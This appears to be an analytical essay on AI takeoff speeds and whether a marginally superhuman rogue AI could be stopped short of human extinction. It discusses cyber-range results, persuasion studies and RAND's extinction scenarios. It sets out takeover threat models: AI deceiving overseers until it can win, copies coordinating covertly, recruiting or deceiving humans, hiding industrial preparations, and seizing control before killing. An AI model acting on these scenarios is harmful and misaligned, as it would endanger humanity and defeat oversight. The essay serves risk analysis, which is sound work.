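# Marginally superhuman AI in a world without a sudden takeoff: how harmful systems could be stopped short of extinction

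## Sudden and gradual AI takeoff

The research group AI Impacts describes AI takeoff roughly as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree about how long this would take. In a sudden takeoff, which many of them call "foom", AI would go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within hours to months, too fast for people to respond. In a gradual takeoff, the same rise would take years, and people would use many systems of intermediate ability along the way.

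How long AI takeoff takes affects whether humanity would survive an AI system that turned against it. In a gradual takeoff, the first systems able to do serious harm should be only marginally superhuman, meaning better than the best people at some important tasks but not able to reliably defeat organised human opposition. If such a system went rogue, acting outside human control in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended, it might kill a great many people, but the survivors could still find it and shut it down before it caused human extinction.

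### The intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting a sudden takeoff is a feedback loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the idea, traces it to a 1965 paper in which the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

AI research is mostly work at a computer: someone has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and tries again. AI systems already do part of this work. As they improve, they do more of it, which speeds up the research and brings the next, more capable system sooner. The large change would come once a system could do the whole job, because a company could then run many copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues,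 2026) examines this case. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are among the 22 people who wrote it. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and copies of a capable enough system could add the equivalent of millions. An upgrade to the underlying model would also reach every copy at once.

Good's "unquestionably" is doubtful. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so progress might not speed up even as the number of artificial researchers grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and dispute it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that no explosion follows if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, or if the self-improvement loop needs something that AI cannot supply, such as more chips. In industries from agriculture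 to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

### The dispute over speed

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. They disagreed mainly about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it could. An AI better than people at building AI would soon build a better one, which would do the same, and within weeks or even hours a single system might be able to take over the world. According to Econlib's summary, Hanson expected superintelligence, if it came at all, to come gradually and in a decentralised way, without a dramatic advantage for whoever moved first.

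The dispute over sudden and gradual takeoff was as much about how concentrated AI capabilities would be as about how fast they would grow. If one project leaps ahead of everyone else, no rival has comparable systems, whereas a broad advance leaves many companies and governments with systems nearly as good as the one that misbehaves.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a testable definition of gradual takeoff in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean an economy growing faster than any in history, though the label has misled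 many people into picturing decades of calm. Christiano expects a slow takeoff partly because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a remarkable thing before they can build the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of world-changing AI would already change a good deal.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff when they debated in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that Christiano expected continuous progress, with the world already looking strange by the time human-level AI arrives, while Yudkowsky expected a phase change.

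Economic output is an awkward measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a small part of the economy, so total output would jump only at the end. Christiano's test would then record a fast takeoff even though technical progress had been gradual. A system might also seize power before output changed at all. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy avoids some of these problems by measuring the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them.

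AI progress can be continuous and still be fast. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and their model contains no discontinuities. They compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

### Why speed matters for survival

In a sudden takeoff, the first dangerous AI system becomes too capable for people to defeat before anyone has studied a system like it. Its makers' safety measures must work the first time, because the system's first attempt against people is decisive and they have no earlier failure to learn from.

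In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems come first. Some of them will misbehave while people can still stop them, and some may try something worse and fail. Developers can study these systems to learn what went wrong, governments have a reason to act, and defenders can use AI systems almost as strong as the harmful ones.

Even a gradual takeoff includes the leap that worries Yudkowsky. At some point AI systems, alone or together, become able to defeat humanity, and every earlier test of a safety measure will have involved systems that could not. People who find gradual progress reassuring answer that a working safety measure fails only if something relevant changes, and that small steps bring small changes. That answer seems strong for ordinary faults but much weaker for deception, because a system that intends harm has a reason to behave well until it could win. A gradual takeoff also leaves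 dangerous systems in many hands for years, which creates many more opportunities for something to go wrong.

### The pace of progress in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. That looks like one speed-up followed by a steady climb. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the index has flaws, and a point on it does not correspond to a fixed amount of research done or harm possible.

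Their own paper tries to supply that meaning. It asks when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The condition is a product of three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If the product of the elasticities is below 1, the loop dies out, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates.

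The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the last term at 6.5, based on the slope of Epoch's index against computing power. There is almost no direct evidence for the middle term. It would have to exceed about 0.15, which means that one more point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

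On these figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency in a year adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 per cent, seven points would roughly triple it, just enough to triple efficiency again the next year without more staff or chips.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, the company's AI model. Claude had advanced 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

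The conclusion is also sensitive to the return to research, which the formula sets at 1. According to 董 (Dong) in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the 22-author paper's central estimates of this return are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three fields of AI research. Those values would lower the threshold to between 13 and 8 per cent. With a return of 1.9, the 9 per cent estimate would already be enough. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

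Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to full automation. If AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range, Dong reports, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of today's progress would take some five weeks. This falls between the classic pictures of a sudden and a gradual takeoff, because people would see it coming but would then have very little time to deliberate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues do not treat this acceleration as certain, since limits on hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

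Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work done by AI does not measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 per cent of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only about a third faster. The harder work left to people would limit the overall speed until almost all of it was automated.

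METR tested whether six AI models could improve code from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR gave each model up to $10,000 to improve the code further, but The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people had needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, so the easy gains had run out. The models might have looked more capable on a less optimised problem.

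Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, improvements can at most double its efficiency before the spurt ends. An acceleration might also stay "narrow", with programming and mathematics advancing quickly while abilities that are harder to test lag behind. Slower feedback loops run through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) finds that economic and technological feedback reinforce each other.

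Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project published an update in November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Yet members of the same group think governments could choose a slower transition. According to Axios' *First look*, they proposed an international deal in 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040, so that the transition would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

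On balance, the measurements fit a fast but still gradual takeoff. They do not show that it will stay gradual, and a sudden takeoff remains a real possibility for the next few years.

### The argument for survival in a gradual takeoff

If the rise does stay gradual, the case that people would stop a harmful system short of extinction has six premises.

1. **The first harmful systems have only a small advantage.** When AI improves in small steps, the first system both able and inclined to do grave harm is one step above systems that people were already handling. Others of about its strength exist at the same time.

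2. **Extinction needs more than intelligence.** A plan to kill everyone needs pathogens, weapons or machines, and it needs them to reach people in every refuge. A system that still depends on human workers for its electricity and chips would also be destroying its own support.

3. **Physical processes are slow and visible.** Cultures have to grow and factories have to go up, however fast the planner thinks. Purchases and shipments leave traces, and the delay gives someone time to notice them.

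4. **Some systems act before they can win.** A system may misjudge its chances, or may expect its developers to replace it before better chances come. Its failure then alerts people to a danger that they had only theorised about.

5. **People and other AI systems can stop them.** Operators can cut power and network access, and investigators can hunt for copies. Defenders can use AI systems of similar ability for the parts of the job that are too fast or too large for people.

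6. **Defences improve faster than attackers.** Beating one system settles little if a stronger one follows next year. Security, monitoring and public health have to gain on each new generation, or at least keep level with it.

The conclusion is only about extinction. Even if every premise holds, a harmful system could still cause a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity (researchers often set the threshold at 10 per cent) but leaves survivors who could recover.

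The argument also does not need all six premises to hold fully. If every harmful system waited until it could win, people would lose their early warnings, but the attack would still have to pass through slow physical steps. But if defences fell steadily behind, success against the early systems would only postpone defeat. Multiplying the six probabilities as if they were independent would be misleading, because the premises tend to fail together. One unexpected jump in ability would enlarge the attacker's advantage, leave defenders with outclassed systems and put their security measures a generation behind, all at the same time.

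## What makes a system marginally superhuman

A marginally superhuman system outdoes the best people at some tasks but could not reliably defeat organised opposition. These are separate claims and need different evidence. Skill tests can show that a system outperforms people at a task, but only a contest against people trying to stop it can show whether it would win. Chess programs, for example, have been far better than any human player for years without posing a threat to anyone.

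Because the definition includes the word "reliably", it covers some very dangerous systems. A system with a one in ten chance of defeating everyone who opposed it would still count as marginally superhuman, because people would usually win.

Whether a system is marginally superhuman also depends on how well people can resist it. The same model could be marginally superhuman where computer networks are well defended and overwhelming where they aren't. An unchanged model could also lose its advantage if people acquired better tools.

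### Quality, speed and copies

A system can outdo people in quality of thought, speed, or the number of copies that work at once. A system with better thought can solve problems that a person could not solve even with unlimited time. A faster system reaches the same answers sooner, and multiple copies can do many jobs at once or divide up a large one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew much the same distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

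These advantages can partly substitute for one another. A fast system can try a hundred approaches while a person tries one, which may look like insight to an observer. But the speed doesn't help if none of the hundred approaches works.

One experiment on persuasion separates speed from quality unusually well. Persuasion matters here because a rogue system that depended on people would have to talk some of them into helping it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, either an AI model or a person tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes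 of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 6 points further on a 100-point scale.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap shrank to 4.1 points. When the researchers instead limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, the gap disappeared. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted.

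Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. When limited to human length and pace, it argued about as well as an excellent debater. This offers little reassurance, since nobody could impose those limits on a rogue system. The people it talked to were also poor at telling its true claims from its false ones.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the experiment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, typically for 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human effect had vanished. In a separate trial, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, but each participant had only a £1 bonus to give. Persuading a laboratory technician to break the law would be much harder, and the technician's friends and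 colleagues might well be more persuasive than a stranger.

Extra copies of a system also help, but less than proportionally. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that putting ten times as many agents on a problem helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as much computation. In one comparison, four agents together used about twice as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as one agent needed for the same result. Because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. If Ord's rate held for larger groups, a thousand agents would help as much as giving a single agent 27 to 125 times as much computation.

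The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, thinks extra agents mostly make work faster and do much less to help solve harder problems. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* is more optimistic about what groups of agents can do, up to a point, and cites OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Settling the disagreement would require finding out what a single agent could have done with far more time.

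These estimates are for many agents working on the same problem, so we can infer little from them about work that splits into separate jobs. A million copies would barely interfere with one another if each tried to deceive a different person or probed a different company's network. A marginally superhuman system might therefore be much more dangerous at fraud or breaking into networks than at inventing new weapons.

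### Superhuman compared with whom

A system can be better than any single expert and still worse than an institution. A hospital or an army divides its work among specialists, checks the results and carries on when one person fails. A system that could beat an institution might still lose to humanity as a whole, which has many institutions, nearly all physical resources and AI tools of its own.

Most published tests use the easiest of these comparisons, a single expert. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs in spring 2026 and was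 the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

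A skilled person could do all of this in a few working days, so these results do not show superhuman quality of thought. The danger lies more in how cheaply someone could repeat the attack with many copies. The networks were also small, and AISI gave the models access to them at the start, employed no defenders and set no penalty for triggering alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI noted that its simulated networks still had no active defenders.

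More capable models have followed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company moved work on its model Astra into more secure research environments, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework.

The same document gives a rather different picture of what AI can do in a research company's everyday, often untidy work. OpenAI regards its systems as an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

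In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam worked out success rates from OpenAI's charts. Without help, the models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, but on METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about three hours.

The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is not quite fair. Researchers may also step in to save time or because they have changed their minds, and in those cases the agent might have succeeded without help. I doubt this explains the whole twelvefold gap.

 

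The 2026 systems are very uneven in ability. Naam thinks that narrow superintelligence already exists in chess, Go and parts of formal mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and so generate endless practice. Yet systems of the same generation often need help with an afternoon of research. A harmful plan would probably involve both kinds of work, so a system's weakest skills could hold up the plan even if its strongest were far beyond any person's. But the system might get around a weakness by paying people to do that part of the work or deceiving them into it.

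### Reliability over long tasks

In AISI's narrower tests, Mythos Preview completed the six longest self-contained tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The later version still failed 4 of its 10 runs through The Last Ones, where small failure rates add up over a long chain of steps.

Suppose that an attack has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p*, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. A success rate of 3 in 10 over 32 steps then implies about 96.3 per cent per step, and 6 in 10 implies about 98.4 per cent. An operation of 320 steps would be like ten such attacks in a row, and the chance of completing it would be tiny. It improves enormously if the system gets one independent second try at each failed step:

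| Runs finished over 32 steps | Success per step | Success over 320 steps, no second tries | Success over 320 steps, one second try per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 0.0006% | 65% |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 0.6% | 92% |

These models look almost certain to fail at long operations in the third column and likely to succeed in the fourth. Both columns use the same measured results, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the system can notice and recover from its mistakes.

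Real systems fall somewhere between the two. A model can already retry within a run, and AISI's success rates include the benefit of those retries. But if a model fails because it does not know what to do, it will probably fail again for the same reason. If every step were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, a model that finished 3 runs in 10 would complete about 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in AISI's tests. Its failed runs got further than this calculation predicts, which suggests that a few hard steps caused many of the failures.

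Ten runs is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the apparent doubling between versions could be partly luck. If the doubling was real, the failure rate per step more than halved. Between two and three more improvements of that size would give a 50 per cent chance of completing 320 steps without any retries.

An attacker can also repeat the operation. Ten independent runs with a 30 per cent chance each would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time if nobody was watching. But failed attacks leave traces. Suppose the runs come one after another, defenders notice half of the failures, and one discovery ends the campaign. The chance of success is then 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 46 per cent, however many copies the attacker has.

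Nobody knows how often defenders would detect a capable AI attacker, and AISI's tests could not measure this because alerts had no consequences. The real break-ins of 2026 are better evidence. A system would also get only one try at some acts, such as openly attacking people, because it could not go back to being a trusted tool if the attack failed.

### Whether human-level copies could be enough

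Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could then earn money to buy hardware for more copies.

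If copies of the system shared an aim that conflicted with humanity's, people would face a hostile population of comparable size and skill. That population could recruit human allies, break into computer systems and establish itself somewhere people could not easily reach, without any single copy having to outthink the best human strategist.

The argument depends on a large amount of hardware and on the copies working together without people noticing until too late. It may also greatly overstate how much research the copies could do together. On Ord's estimate, a hundred million copies working on a single problem would be worth only about 7,000 to 400,000 times as much as one, though this extrapolates his figures far beyond anything anyone has measured. The estimate does not apply to separate jobs such as fraud.

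Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that intelligence is such a large advantage. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that people owe their dominance over other animals more to cooperation and knowledge passed down over many generations than to individual cleverness. A person alone in a forest is not especially powerful, and a new AI system would face a society that already had both cooperation and accumulated knowledge. Grace also suggests that people with good tools, including AI systems that pursue no goals of their own, might perform about as well as an independent AI agent. In some tasks there may be little room to do better than people already do.

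The persuasion experiment gives her some support. The AI had little or no advantage over coached debaters when length and pace were the same, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting so that no debater could use AI-written text. A debater with an AI assistant might have closed much of the gap.

But Grace's point about cooperation also supports Karnofsky's argument. If societies are powerful because their members share knowledge and divide labour, a society of AI copies could be powerful for the same reasons, and its members could exchange information much faster than people do. Grace's argument is therefore weaker against a large population of copies with their own hardware than against a single brilliant system that has to act through human institutions.

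Human-level ability seems enough for copies of an AI to pose a serious threat, but not enough for them to win reliably. People would start with control of the chips, the power stations and almost everything else the copies needed, and would have AI tools too. The copies would have their best chance if people handed over much of that control before realising anything was wrong.

### How long AI stays near human level

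All of this would matter less if marginally superhuman systems existed only briefly. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that AI will not stay near human level for long. Human ability is not a natural limit for AI. Brains must fit inside a skull and run on very little energy, but developers can give an AI system more hardware and keep improving its design.

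A reply in the essay's comments accepts that the period might last only a few years, but argues that even this would change the world in which stronger systems arrive. There is good reason to think so, because people could learn from early failures and use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. But they might also come to rely on AI for work they could no longer do without it, which would make a later system harder to switch off.

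AI systems would keep improving even during a few years near human level. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years. AISI does not offer this as a forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend.

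Mathematics may show how quickly AI can pass through the human range. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who notes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and had solved a major open problem by 2026. Patel expects AI research to follow, because it also rewards persistence and combining known ideas. Naam's distinction applies here, because a computer can check a proof immediately, whereas researchers may need weeks and a lot of computing power to find out whether a new training method works.

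Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that the loop may be stronger than Naam thinks. Noahpinion reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in the company's progress. The study used Anthropic's own capability measure and unpublished data, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

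Some forecasters have since shortened their estimates sharply. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until safety and security are much better. The post's own estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 is somewhat below 50 per cent, and it warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default.

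The commenter's reply is convincing if the period lasts three years, but much less so if it lasts six months. Six months is enough time for companies to patch software and restrict access to their models, but not to rebuild electricity grids or establish new public health systems.

Developers could deliberately lengthen the period, but OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting one model may not be enough. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training workloads it analysed. Its researchers offset about 85 per cent of that reduction by moving work to other models.

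## What it would take to kill everyone

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Extinction would be much harder to cause than collapse, because the last people would be the hardest to kill. A disaster that destroyed every large city might barely touch a remote island or a polar research station.

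*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the main possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear war, disease and climate change, and calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several of them together. A disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

### The RAND study

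In May 2025 the American research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and counted only the complete disappearance of the species as extinction.

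Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out what an AI would need to cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

Disproving the hypothesis requires showing conclusively that some scenario would kill everyone. A scenario that only might do so is not enough, so a failure to disprove the hypothesis is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

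**Nuclear war.** The team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war: a government could give it a role in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. None seemed to lead to extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

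Climate scientists disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, and a rival model that predicts much less soot. RAND's conclusion holds either way, since even the higher estimate leaves billions alive.

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species eventually. An attacker who wanted to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors from a world population of about 8.2 billion would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

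Lethality is only half of this calculation, because a disease also has to reach people:

survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave about 8 million survivors. Making it deadlier would not reduce that number. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they heard what was happening.

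The number of survivors is also a crude guide to whether the species would recover. If 800,000 people worldwide survived at random, a city of a million would contain about 100 of them, and they would have no working services. Five thousand people on an island with its own farms and fishing boats might have better prospects.

The report is more cautious than the article. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could neither determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Other experts disagree widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites one pair of researchers who consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, and Toby Ord, who puts the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

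The team did not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

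Isolation would protect nobody from this. The attacker's difficulty would be running an enormous chemical industry beforehand without international monitors discovering its purpose. The Sociable quotes the team's judgement that the scenario is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure what AI would contribute. People with enough factories might be able to do the same without AI.

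RAND's results are therefore less reassuring than its hypothesis. The team dismissed nuclear war as a cause of extinction, left open whether disease could cause it, and accepted that extreme heating could kill everyone. They also recognised that an attacker might combine methods. For example, a disease might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

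The conclusion about nuclear war also depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees that a full-scale nuclear war would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter now, but warns that this could change if AI and automation made the world's industry orders of magnitude larger. Countries could then build much larger arsenals. RAND's analysis applies best to the first marginally superhuman systems, because they would appear in a world much like the present one, and less well to systems that arrive after a decade of very rapid industrial growth.

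### The four requirements

From the three cases the RAND team drew a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep operating without people, because society would start to collapse before the last survivors were dead.

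Vermeer says the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The argument that killing everyone requires a deliberate aim is convincing for an attack by disease. Isolated communities would have to be searched out on purpose, and a system that aimed only to remove opposition would have little reason to pursue a fishing village after defeating every army. But the aim could come from a person. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a catastrophe caused by misuse may begin with a system that works as intended.

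A system could also kill people through indifference, for example by changing the environment on a huge scale for some other purpose. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes this as a possible result of losing control of a highly capable AI. Such a project would be very hard to hide, so a marginally superhuman system could probably complete it only if people had already lost the ability to intervene.

Killing everyone would clearly require some physical control, because a plan has to be carried out. Human help could partly replace direct control, since the system could pay or deceive people who operate the equipment, or a government could hand over control voluntarily. In RAND's disease scenario, according to The Sociable, the AI needs either human assistance or capable general-purpose robots. Human helpers would become less useful towards the end, because they would be dying too.

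An AI system trying to kill everyone would need to hide its actions only while people could still interfere. For a marginally superhuman system, that would be most of the operation, while a vastly superhuman system might not need to hide at all. The need to hide therefore protects people much more in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one.

The last requirement applies because current AI depends on human workers. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a breakdown of arguments about AI risk, one speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI systems that can maintain themselves. The speaker argues that if such an AI destroyed civilisation, it would stop running when the power stations and data centres failed, and some people would survive.

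That argument works well for disease, where someone or something has to deal with the survivors, but not for the heating scenario, because gases already in the atmosphere would go on warming the planet after every computer had stopped. The Sociable's summary of the heating case lists only three minimum capabilities (organising the manufacture, hiding it and having the objective) and does not include survival without people.

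An AI also might not have to kill everyone itself. The RAND team warned that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe and might die out as a result. Vermeer's claim that every extinction attempt needs all four capabilities is therefore too strong. The list describes well what an attack by disease would require, but it is less reliable for other routes.

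### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory rejected RAND's approach in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that those who seize power do so by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, and seldom begin by killing everyone. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later "by any means and over any timespan".

The group gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the raid killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands then surrendered. RAND had asked how an attacker could go from killing 99.99 per cent of people to killing everyone, but killing 0.01 per cent might be enough to win control.

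The comparison leaves out that a German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands, and that the Dutch expected more cities to burn if they held out. An AI would need comparable force behind its threats. Also, a population that knew its attacker meant to kill everyone would have nothing to gain by surrendering.

But an attacker can hide such an aim or adopt it later. The occupation of the Netherlands shows what control makes possible. The occupiers went on to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, with the help of population registers and local officials. Armies from outside eventually ended the occupation, but if an AI controlled the whole world, no one outside its control would be left to help.

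The group also objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods, and that people cannot predict what something vastly smarter than they are would do. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to rule out extinction by a superintelligence. It is weaker against marginally superhuman systems, whose options would be closer to those human experts can imagine.

A commenter on the reply defended RAND's narrower question. The commenter argued that any rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the obvious way to refute RAND would be to describe a strategy its team had missed. In the commenter's view, losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of killing everyone, and the reply had unfairly switched the question from extinction to loss of control.

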